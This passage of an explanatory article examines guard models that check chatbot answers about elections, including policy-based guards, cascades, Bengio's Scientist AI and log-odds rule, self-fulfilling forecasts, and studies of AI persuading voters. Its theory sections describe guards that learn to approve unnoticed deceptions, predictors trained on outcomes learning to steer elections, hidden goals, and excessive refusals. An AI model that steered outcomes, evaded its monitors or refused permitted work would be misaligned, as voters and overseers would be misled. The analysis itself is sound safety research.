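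A debate is also slow because two rounds and a verdict take five model calls, plus the search for passages. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge the extra delay.

Written reasons make a guard easier to audit because staff can see which rule it cited, but they don't prove how it reached the verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented policy language. *ConsisGuard* (2026) therefore argues for testing whether the reasons apply the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from them. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policy-reading guards, requires a model to identify every rule that an exchange breaks, so a guard gets no credit for correctly blocking an answer under the wrong rule.

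### One answer, checked step by step

Suppose the fictional Alder County has just changed its rule on postal votes. A ballot used to count if it was postmarked by election day, but now it must arrive by 8 p.m. that day. A user asks when the polls close and whether they can still vote by post. The answering model drafts this reply: "Polls close at 8 p.m. on Tuesday. You can also vote by post, as long as your ballot is postmarked by Tuesday."

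The guard receives the question, the draft answer, the county's current official page and the policy below. The policy is invented, but it has the four parts that OpenAI recommends. A real policy would need more examples.

| Part | Text of the policy |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Check the answer against the official page. Return 1 for a violation, 0 for no violation, or "review" if the page does not settle the question. Give the rule number and a one-sentence reason. |
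| Definitions | "Voting procedure" means who may vote, and when, where and how. "Campaign message" means a text that urges people to vote for or against a candidate. |
| Criteria | E1: The answer must not contradict the official page on voting procedure. E2: The answer must not contain campaign messages tailored to more than 20 recipients. Comparing candidates and writing a single speech are allowed. |
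| Examples | "Polls close at 9 p.m.", when the page gives 8 p.m.: 1, E1. A speech accusing the mayor of neglecting housing: 0. |

The guard might reason as follows. The draft makes two claims about voting procedure. The closing time matches the official page, but the claim about postal votes doesn't, because the page requires ballots to arrive by 8 p.m. and makes no exception for postmarks. The draft therefore breaks E1. E2 doesn't apply because the draft contains no campaign messages.

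The verdict is "1, E1: The answer accepts a postmark by election day, but ballots must arrive by 8 p.m." The guardrail can return the draft to the answering model with this explanation and then check the corrected version.

If the neighbouring county still accepts postmarks, the same draft is correct there. The guard should pass it once the software supplies that county's page, with no change to the model or the policy. Without an official page, the guard might rely on training data from when Alder County still accepted postmarks and approve the incorrect draft. The "review" option helps only if the guard detects that the information is missing.

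An operator could get some of the same benefit from Llama Guard by rewriting the category descriptions in the prompt, which Meta allows. But Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of categories, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to work through whatever policy it receives.

Neither design supplies facts that nobody has put in the prompt, such as whether 200 tailored messages are meant for fake accounts.

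### Reasoning without writing it down

Written reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) introduces CoLaGuard, a guard model that keeps most of the benefit of reasoning without writing it out.

The researchers first trained the model to write its reasons step by step before giving a label. They then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, removing one written step per stage of training. In a hidden step, the model blends its internal state, a long list of numbers, with a weighted average of the words it would probably have written, and takes the result as its next input instead of choosing a word. The blend helps because the underlying model learned to take words as input, and raw internal states can disrupt it. The finished guard takes six hidden steps and then labels the request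 and the answer.

The researchers compared it with GuardReasoner, which was trained on the same examples but writes out its reasoning, and with Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason at all. All three have about 8 billion parameters, and the times are for one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Guard model | Time per check | Tokens written | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (no reasoning) | 111 ms | 4 | 75.6% |
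| CoLaGuard (hidden reasoning) | 342 ms | 13 | 83.8% |
| GuardReasoner (written reasoning) | 4,408 ms | 289 | 83.8% |

CoLaGuard matched the written reasoning in about a thirteenth of the time. A chatbot user would barely notice CoLaGuard's pause, but would wait more than four extra seconds for the written reasoning.

When Sai and colleagues ran the finished guard with no hidden steps, it still scored 80.9%, keeping about two-thirds of its lead over Llama Guard 3. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from training on better examples, including the written reasons, and less from the extra computation that hidden steps add during the check.

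CoLaGuard has two drawbacks for elections. The researchers tested it on general harmfulness, not on policies supplied at run time, so there is no evidence that it could apply Alder County's new rule. It also gives staff no written reasons for its judgments. Sai and colleagues note that this may make biases picked up in training harder to detect, which matters for a guard that handles political speech.

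Later designs try to combine speed with written policies. *LPG* (2026) uses hidden reasoning over a policy that the operator supplies. *SingGuard* (2026) can stop after a quick verdict when it is confident, or work through the rules one by one when someone needs to audit the decision. *AdaGuard* (2026) learns which policies need reasoning. By the end of training, its two versions reasoned on roughly 43% and 50% of policies. *AdaGuard* reports an F1 of 88.2% on changing policies with a 4-billion-parameter model, close to the 88.8% of a general model more than six times its size. This makes it considerably more plausible that a small guard could keep up with election rules, although a high average over many policies doesn't guarantee a good result on any one of them.

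### Cheap checks first

Another way to save time is a cascade, in which a fast check screens everything and passes some cases to a slower one. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed policy. The classifiers need high recall, because any content they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner.

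If the fast check takes time *t*₁, the slow one takes *t*₂, and a share *q* of answers goes on to the slow one, the average delay is *t*₁ + *q* × *t*₂. With Llama Guard 3 as the fast check and GuardReasoner as the slow one, sending every answer to both would take about 4.5 seconds. Roughly 0.5% of the US Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample concerned elections. If only that share of answers went on to GuardReasoner, the average delay would fall to 0.13 seconds, but people asking about elections would still wait 4.5 seconds.

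A cascade can also miss violations at either check. If the first check forwards 95% of violations to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% overall.

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, mainly to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. Its researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had language models generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier scores the text as the answering model produces it and can stop an answer partway through, so the system can show text before the whole answer has been checked. The original system increased the computing needed by about 24% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

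The successor, from January 2026, is a cascade of two classifiers. A very small one screens every exchange by reading the answering model's internal activity, which the system has to compute anyway. It sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that reads the request and answer together, since an answer in code words may look harmless without the request that set up the code. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% more computation and refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests.

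An election guardrail could copy the cascade, but its first check should select answers for closer review by subject rather than by how suspicious they look. "Your polling station is the library on Elm Street" doesn't look suspicious, even if the station has moved to the school, so a first check for signs of danger would release it. If the first check flagged every claim about how to vote, this answer would go to a guard with the official list of polling stations. Such claims make up a small share of most chatbots' traffic, so checking all of them carefully may be practical.

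Careful checking can still take a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel, so that the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if the tool finds a problem. This works reasonably well for a long conversation that is drifting towards something dangerous, but less well for a wrong closing time, because the user may have read the answer and left before the correction arrives.

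### Blocking or warning

Most of these designs lead to a hard block, which stops the answer if the guard flags a problem. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the guard's warning to the answering model as advice instead. Its guard, GuardAdvisor, reads the user's request and writes a label and a short explanation. If it flags a problem, the software adds the explanation to the request before the answering model replies. The guard can also flag harmless requests that the model might answer badly, such as a request for live information that the model doesn't have.

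Warning the answering model instead of blocking its answer suits many election questions. When someone asks where to vote, a hard block may leave them without an answer. A warning that polling places may have changed could lead the model to include that uncertainty in its answer and refer the person to the official lookup page.

In the researchers' test of user requests, GuardAdvisor correctly recognised 95% of harmless requests and 86% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 94% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. A mistaken warning inconveniences the user much less than a mistaken refusal, so a service that uses warnings can tolerate more false positives.

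The warnings also improved answers to some harmless requests. An AI judge compared replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with and without GuardAdvisor's advice. It preferred the reply written with advice in 69% of cases that tested honesty about the model's limits, and in 63% of cases with typing errors or other noise. These comparisons support using advice to make answers more careful, but they don't establish that a warned model will refuse a request it should refuse.

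The delay is small if few requests need a second attempt. GuardAdvisor added 2% to 3% to total response time when one request in 1,000 was harmful, and 8% to 10% when one in ten was. Huang and colleagues also suggest running the guard while the answering model is writing, and interrupting only if the guard flags a problem.

GuardAdvisor gives its advice before the model drafts an answer and never reads the answer, so it is not an output guardrail. It could warn the model to be careful about Alder County's postal votes, and the model could still give the old rule. It also leaves the final decision to the answering model, which is a poor choice if someone has already tricked that model into writing for 200 fake voters. An election service could use advice before the draft and then block drafts with clear violations, such as a deadline that contradicts the official page.

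## How could a guard model forecast what an answer will do?

A forecasting guard checking the 200 tailored messages would treat the user's purpose as uncertain. It would estimate how likely the user is to run fake accounts, what would happen if they did, and how much of that would happen even without the answer. So far this is mostly theory, developed by Yoshua Bengio and various colleagues in papers from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first paper also includes an experiment on a simulated slot machine.

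### The most worried member of the committee

A guard has to estimate the harm an answer might do without knowing which theory of the world is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if most members are wrong about the harm. Using the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is safer, because the true probability can't be higher than that.

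Followed literally, this advice would block almost everything, since someone can always invent a theory in which a harmless answer leads to disaster. The paper therefore counts only plausible theories. In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a weight, called its prior probability, and evidence shifts weight towards the theories that predicted it best. The guard ranks the theories by their current weights. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction *β* of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then:

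P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

If the true theory is one of the candidates from the start and *β* is smaller than *δ* times its prior weight, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

As an invented example, suppose a guard has three theories about how voters would react to a misleading reply.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
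|---|---|---|
| Voters ignore the reply | 70% | 0.1% |
| Some voters act on it | 25% | 2% |
| It spreads widely | 5% | 30% |

With *β* = 0.1, the guard drops the third theory because its 5% weight is less than a tenth of the total, and the bound is 2%. With *β* = 0.04, the guard keeps the third theory and the bound rises to 30%, although the evidence hasn't changed. The ordinary weighted average is about 2.1% in both cases, so the bound can be less cautious than the average.

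The guarantee requires a very small *β*. If the true theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the owner wants 95% confidence, *β* must be below 0.00005. The guard then has to consider many theories far less likely than the third one in the table. A more basic problem for elections is that nobody can list theories of voter behaviour and be sure that one of them is right.

The paper proves a simpler bound for independent observations from a process that never changes. The guard multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest result. After enough data, that theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is needed, and a campaign changes over time.

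The researchers tried both bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden pattern determined each arm's average payout, and the agent revised its beliefs about the pattern after every pull. An episode lasted up to 25 pulls, but ended early if a payout exceeded a limit and made the machine explode. The agent favoured arms with high expected payouts, so its pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. The guardrails rejected any pull whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a threshold.

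Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on *β*. When *β* was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little. It rejected few pulls when *β* was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did roughly as well as a guardrail that used the plain weighted average. The simpler bound was about as restrictive as the first bound with a low *β*, though the simpler bound assumes independent data and the experiment's data were not independent.

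Even a guardrail with access to the hidden pattern allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%. If each pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

This is modest support for the theory. The machine had only 1,024 possible hidden patterns, so a computer could consider them all, yet the bound had a clear advantage over the average only if the owner would accept a great many refusals. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include limiting this excess caution, finding the worrying theories quickly enough, and stopping an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

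They also point out that the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. For an election guard, the records would probably be complaints and fact-checks, so the guard might learn to predict complaints instead of deception. A lie that nobody notices produces no complaint. Keeping several plausible theories helps because the guard can still act on the one in which unnoticed lies count as harm.

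### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complete system around this idea, called Scientist AI because its task is to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

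The design separates what people write from what is true. If a thousand posts claim that a polling station has closed, the system should record that those posts exist. It should treat whether the station has closed as a separate question, because the posts may have another explanation, such as a coordinated hoax.

A prediction about an election might change the result, and a user might ask the system for propaganda tailored to sway voters. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that a second instance of Scientist AI check each answer without editing it. The system would withhold any answer that would affect the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, "such as influencing elections". This proposal directly addresses election influence, but it is only an outline.

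The guard would consider the plausible interpretations of the safety rule, estimate the probability that the answer violates at least one of them, and reject the answer if that probability is too high. This makes it harder to exploit a loophole in the wording, but a rule as vague as "influencing elections" could plausibly be read to prohibit even an answer that gives the polling hours.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing language model to write short explanations and estimate risks. In the long term, they would train a new model from scratch, because a model trained to imitate human text may also pick up human aims. They require the guard to be at least as capable as the model it checks, so running it on every answer would take a lot of computing power.

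### The log-odds rule

The 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor turns the general idea into an exact rule. The owner describes a harmful event *H* in words, such as "at least 1,000 people in Alder County miss the postal deadline because of false information". The predictor then estimates the probability of *H* twice, once for releasing the answer and once for withholding it. Both estimates are conditional on the circumstances *c*, which include the question and, optionally, earlier exchanges.

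The rule compares log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, written logit(*p*), are the natural logarithm of the odds. The increase in risk is:

*Δ* = logit P(*H* | *c*, release) − logit P(*H* | *c*, withhold)

The guardrail withholds the answer if *Δ* is at least *α*, a threshold the owner sets, and otherwise releases it. Suppose releasing the answer raises the probability of *H* from 1% to 1.5%. The log-odds rise from about −4.60 to −4.18, so *Δ* is about 0.41. A guardrail with *α* = 0.3 would withhold the answer, and one with *α* = 0.5 would release it.

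In this formula, releasing and withholding the answer are interventions, so the predictor has to estimate what releasing the answer would cause. This can differ from what usually happens when systems release such answers. For example, a chatbot probably talks about long queues most often on days when queues are long. Turnout might be lower on those days, but the queues would be the cause rather than the chatbot.

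Because the rule uses log-odds, the same threshold allows very different changes in probability, depending on the starting probability. The table shows how high the risk after release must be before each guardrail withholds the answer.

| Risk if withheld | Limit at *α* = 0.3 | Limit at *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0135% | 0.0165% |
| 1% | 1.35% | 1.64% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

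The rule is strict about rare disasters, which suits Bengio and colleagues' main concern with catastrophes, but looser about events that are as likely as not. If *H* already has a 50% chance of happening, an answer could add seven percentage points and still pass at *α* = 0.3.

The 200 messages are an example of how the rule would work when the user's purpose is unknown. Suppose *H* is the event that the user deceives at least 50 voters about who is writing to them, and the guard assigns a 5% chance that the user runs fake accounts. If the user runs fake accounts, *H* has a 60% chance with the messages and a 40% chance without them, since the user could write some by hand. If the user is an honest volunteer, the chance is 0.1% either way. Averaged over both cases, the risk is about 3.1% with release and 2.1% without, so *Δ* is about 0.40. The stricter guardrail withholds the messages and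 the looser one releases them.

Now suppose another chatbot would readily write the messages, so that withholding them only reduces the 60% to 58%. *Δ* falls to about 0.03, and both guardrails release the messages. Even if the guard were 90% sure that the accounts were fake, *Δ* would be only about 0.07. Because the rule measures the difference an answer makes, a guardrail using it can help someone who is almost certainly cheating if they could easily get the same help elsewhere. If every company used the rule, each guardrail might release the messages because the others would. An owner who objects to taking part in deception therefore needs a conduct rule as well.

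The choice of baseline matters too. Bengio and colleagues restrict the rule to situations where withholding is the cautious option, and say that other situations need a separate analysis. For a question about polling hours, the result depends on what *H* covers. If *H* includes people missing the vote because they lack correct information, a refusal raises the risk and a correct answer passes easily. If *H* covers only deception, the calculation leaves out the harm from refusing.

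### Why the predictor must have no stake in the result

The rule depends on accurate estimates from the predictor, but the obvious way to improve them could make the system dangerous. Suppose developers publish election forecasts, wait for the results, and reward the predictor when it was right. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, the predictor can score higher by choosing the one that makes the result easier to predict. Training would then favour predictors that steer elections, even though nobody intended this.

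A guard trained on complaints would have a similar problem. If developers rewarded it when few voters complained, it could learn to approve the deceptions that voters are least likely to notice.

The 2026 design therefore trains the predictor on a fixed set of records. The training objective measures how far its probabilities are from the posterior, the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning would derive from those records and the prior. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor for what its answers cause, so developers may not save several versions and keep the one that performs best after release. They may add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

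The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, since the guardrail depends on those forecasts, but it should not prefer some consequences over others. Bengio and colleagues therefore call it "disinterested." To avoid *H*, separate software that people can inspect applies the threshold and the rule for withholding answers.

The paper also defines this neutrality mathematically. If two candidates' prospects look identical on all the evidence, swapping their names in every possible future turns a predictor whose errors help the first into one whose errors help the second. Neutral training must treat these two predictors exactly alike. The paper proves that the ideal posterior has this symmetry. But real candidates' prospects are rarely so symmetric, and the condition gives no protection when they aren't. The paper also acknowledges that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

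Developers would have to build this predictor from scratch, because starting from an existing language model would carry over any aims that model had learned. The safety argument would therefore not apply to a guard made by fine-tuning a present-day chatbot, as in the short-term plan. The paper sets requirements for converting ordinary text into suitable records but does not provide a finished method.

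### What the safety theorem proves

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H*, over all its answers together, by more than a limit that the owner sets. The comparison is with a system that always withholds its answers. The theorem measures this increase with the ideal posterior's probabilities, so it covers harm that the available evidence makes foreseeable, not everything that later happens. It states that:

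P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Possible untrained predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by their distance from the ideal. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the same is true of all the bands together. The theorem doesn't show that *C* and *R* are small, which is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that *R* should be small because serious harm needs many errors that fit together.

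They illustrate the argument about *R* with the mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users vulnerable. Suppose the harm requires the guard to approve 100 dangerous turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the number is so small almost entirely because the calculation treats them as independent. If the guard fails to recognise that flattery can harm people, that one failure could cause all 10,000 errors. In the extreme case where one error always brings the rest, the share is 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper acknowledges that its argument weakens if harmful errors coincide with common ways of being wrong.

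The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it gives the same estimate whenever the question and circumstances are the same. If it wrongly rates a false polling date as harmless, the guardrail may release that date to everyone who asks, and one error could affect thousands of voters. The theorem is meant for harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones, so it is little reassurance here.

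Several other election failures are also outside its scope.

| What goes wrong | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| The guard's errors combine to help one candidate, far beyond what chance would produce | Yes, if *C* and *R* are small |
| Someone uses an honest predictor to plan a deceptive campaign | No, because this is misuse |
| The guard approves an old polling address because its data are out of date | No, because this is an honest mistake |
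| The owner's definition of *H* leaves out a kind of deception | No, because the theorem takes *H* as given |
| Many answers below the threshold *α* add up to a large effect | Only if the owner separately shows that the ideal guard would keep the total within the limit |

So the theorem mainly addresses the fear that the guard itself will quietly steer events, which would matter a great deal for a very capable guard used by millions of people. Most of the election problems that companies face today are in the other rows. The log-odds rule might still catch some of them, such as the fake accounts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

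The paper replies to several objections, including that a predictor might develop hidden goals by accident, even if training never rewards them. It answers that a hidden goal would have to appear in the predictor's explanations or cause a pattern of coordinated errors, and that such patterns are rare. This reply depends on the same claim that *R* is small, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts it. The paper says that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Testers could show that *R* isn't small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

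Another objection is that the predictor might contain information that it doesn't report. The design would make it give its reasons as ordinary statements, such as "this user controls several accounts", each with a probability that contributes to the final estimate. An auditor could then question the individual steps. This solves only part of the problem, because some of the model's information may be impossible to put into words.

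Bengio and colleagues agree that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible for anything as complicated as the real world. They recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. This is sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but less attractive for political questions, where uncertainty is normal and a cautious guard might refuse to answer much of what voters want to know.

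A philosophical objection is that many contested claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The design avoids taking sides by recording who made each claim, and its accuracy guarantees apply only to statements with a definite answer. An election owner should therefore define *H* concretely, for example as "the message gives the wrong deadline" rather than "the message is manipulative", which may not have a definite answer.

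A guard model only needs to predict what an answer will do, and other software can act on the prediction. The objection that a system without goals would lose out to more active competitors is therefore weaker for a guard model than for a general assistant.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Long before AI, social scientists worried that publishing an election forecast could change the result. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public predictions were impossible because people react to them. Two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon on election predictions and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a correct prediction can exist even if people react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea from these papers to its revival in machine learning in 2020 as performative prediction.

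The argument can be drawn as a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting vote share on the vertical axis. If small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the vote, the curve must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal. A forecast at that point is self-consistent because it comes true after voters have read it.

Suppose a candidate would get 45% of the vote with no forecast, and voters lean slightly towards whoever is ahead. If a forecast *p* reaches everyone, the candidate's vote share is 0.45 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5). Publishing 45% reduces the share to 44%, and publishing 44% reduces it to 43.8%. Further corrections converge on 43.75%, the only forecast that matches the result it produces, because it is the only solution to *p* = 0.45 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5). An accurate answer therefore lowers the candidate's share by 1.25 percentage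 points compared with no answer.

In this example, the accurate forecast still widens the candidate's deficit, but it avoids the worst outcome, which is changing who wins a two-way race. An inaccurate forecast could do that, as when a candidate who would win with 50.5% if nobody published a forecast drops to 49.5% and loses after a false forecast of 45%.

Whether the log-odds rule withholds the accurate forecast depends on the owner's choice of *H*. Suppose *H* is "the candidate loses", and the actual share varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 2 points. Publishing the forecast raises the chance of losing by only half a percentage point, from about 99.38% to 99.91%. But *Δ* is about 1.9, so both guardrails would withhold an honest and almost irrelevant forecast. An *H* limited to false information would avoid this mistake.

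The 0.2 in the example is an invented effect size, and even the direction of the real effect is uncertain. Voters may move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or towards the one that is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong each effect is. If the value were −0.2, the self-consistent forecast would be about 45.8%, and publishing it would help the candidate. A guard that assumed the wrong sign would therefore misjudge which side the forecast helps.

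One response is to ask for a forecast that ignores its own effect. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, is designed to give such forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the design, in which a subsystem occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it. Developers can use these occasions to train the oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the oracle then has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because its reward no longer depends on what happens when people read its answers.

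In the example, the counterfactual oracle answers 45%. If someone publishes that answer, the candidate gets 44%. The oracle has no reason to manipulate the vote, but its answer still affects the vote and turns out slightly wrong. Heitzig objects that the question is about the wrong world, since a person who asks it intends to read the answer.

This criticism matters less for a guardrail. The 45% is a reasonable estimate of what would happen if the system withheld the forecast. The guard has to compare that with what would happen after release, which a counterfactual oracle is not designed to estimate. The Scientist AI proposal covers both by using one instance to answer the counterfactual question and another to check the effect of revealing the answer. It also warns about assumptions that contradict the training data, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition is impossible.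 The predictor could then output any number and it would count as correct.

Many questions can be answered without forecasting the answer's effects. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) recommends asking an ordinary oracle questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone hears them, such as when the polls close. It also allows questions where releasing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If a candidate would lose with 45% of the vote when the oracle stays silent and 44% when it answers, "Who will win?" passes this test because the candidate loses either way. "What share will the candidate get, to the nearest percent?" fails because answering changes the share. An election chatbot could therefore reduce the problem by giving less precise forecasts.

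Sometimes a forecast is useful because it prevents what it predicts. If a chatbot warns that thousands of postal votes will probably arrive late, people may post them earlier and make the warning false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people want this effect when they ask an oracle about future risks. The log-odds rule handles such warnings well because they make the harm less likely, whereas a system designed only for accuracy might withhold them.

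The problem is harder when several forecasts would come true. Imagine a small party in a country where parties need 5% of the vote to enter parliament. If a trusted chatbot predicts 3%, supporters give up on the party and it gets 3%, but if the chatbot predicts 7%, they stay and it gets 7%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the system can't use accuracy to choose between them, and its choice determines whether the party enters parliament.

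In the 2026 design, the software around the predictor makes this choice using written criteria that people can audit. It might choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of *H*. If no self-consistent forecast exists, it can choose the forecast closest to its expected result. Written criteria are better than a hidden preference inside the model, but here using any criterion to select a single number also means selecting a political outcome.

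Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. The set must contain every result that could follow if readers adopted any part of it, and nothing else. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it. If the answer must be an interval, then for a simple forecast, under fairly mild conditions, it runs from the result without a forecast to the self-consistent result that repeated correction would reach.

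For the candidate in the first example, the answer would be "between 43.75% and 45%". Suppose the small party would get 6% without any forecast, and repeated correction leads to 7%. The answer would then be "between 6% and 7%", which leaves out 3%, even though 3% is equally self-consistent. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent value, so its range would be 3% to 7%. This version treats both outcomes alike but gives voters much less information. People would still have to choose between the two versions, but they could do so before knowing which party would benefit.

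A range still influences voters, since they can infer from "between 43.75% and 45%" that the candidate is behind. Heitzig accepts this influence because people consult an oracle to act on its answers. The guardrail's owner may not, so the guard would still need to decide whether to release the range.

Heitzig suggests that the guard could use ranges for its own harm estimates too, which would let it release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. Suppose the risk is 1% if the system withholds an answer and between 1.2% and 1.8% if the system releases it. *Δ* is then between about 0.18 and 0.60. This range includes the limit *α* = 0.5, so the guard can't determine whether the answer exceeds it and could send the case to a person. If forecasts of voter behaviour are usually this uncertain, that person will have many cases to review.

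## How well can a model foresee an answer's effect on voters?

To apply the log-odds rule to elections, a guard model has to predict how an answer will affect voters. Researchers have measured how far conversations with AI models shift political opinions, but they have much less evidence about effects on votes. They have also tested whether models can foresee harm, though mostly harm that AI agents might cause while carrying out tasks in software or in simulated homes.

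### How far a conversation shifts opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of the persuasion experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In the persuasion groups, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by 9.4 points, averaged across versions of the experiment.

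Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message instead. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9, about two-thirds of the shift the same models produced in conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three other experiments, with 4,829 participants, in which reading a model's message changed attitudes, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. A single answer checked by a guard can therefore have a measurable effect by itself.

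*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in the same month, studied real elections. Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports more than 2,300 US participants and an average shift of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved the most. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

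David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with advertisements more directly, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. A short video by a human advocate raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers based their estimate on an earlier study.

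Skilled people are also less persuasive than AI models, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the models shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

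A guardrail needs to estimate the effect of releasing an answer compared with withholding it. The control group in the *Science* study resembles users whose chatbot withheld its answer. Many of the *Nature* results instead compare people who heard the case for one candidate with people who heard the case for the other, so the difference reflects the effects of both cases. A guardrail that treated this difference as the effect of releasing one answer would overestimate that effect.

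### How much of the shift lasts

Most of the effect fades within a month. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and in the American part of the *Nature* study, about a third did.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their later experiments, typically ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

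A single conversation still had some effect long afterward, so participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But because much of the effect fades, a guardrail model would have to account for the date of the vote when it forecasts an answer's influence.

### From opinions to votes

A shift in opinion doesn't necessarily change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the opponent.

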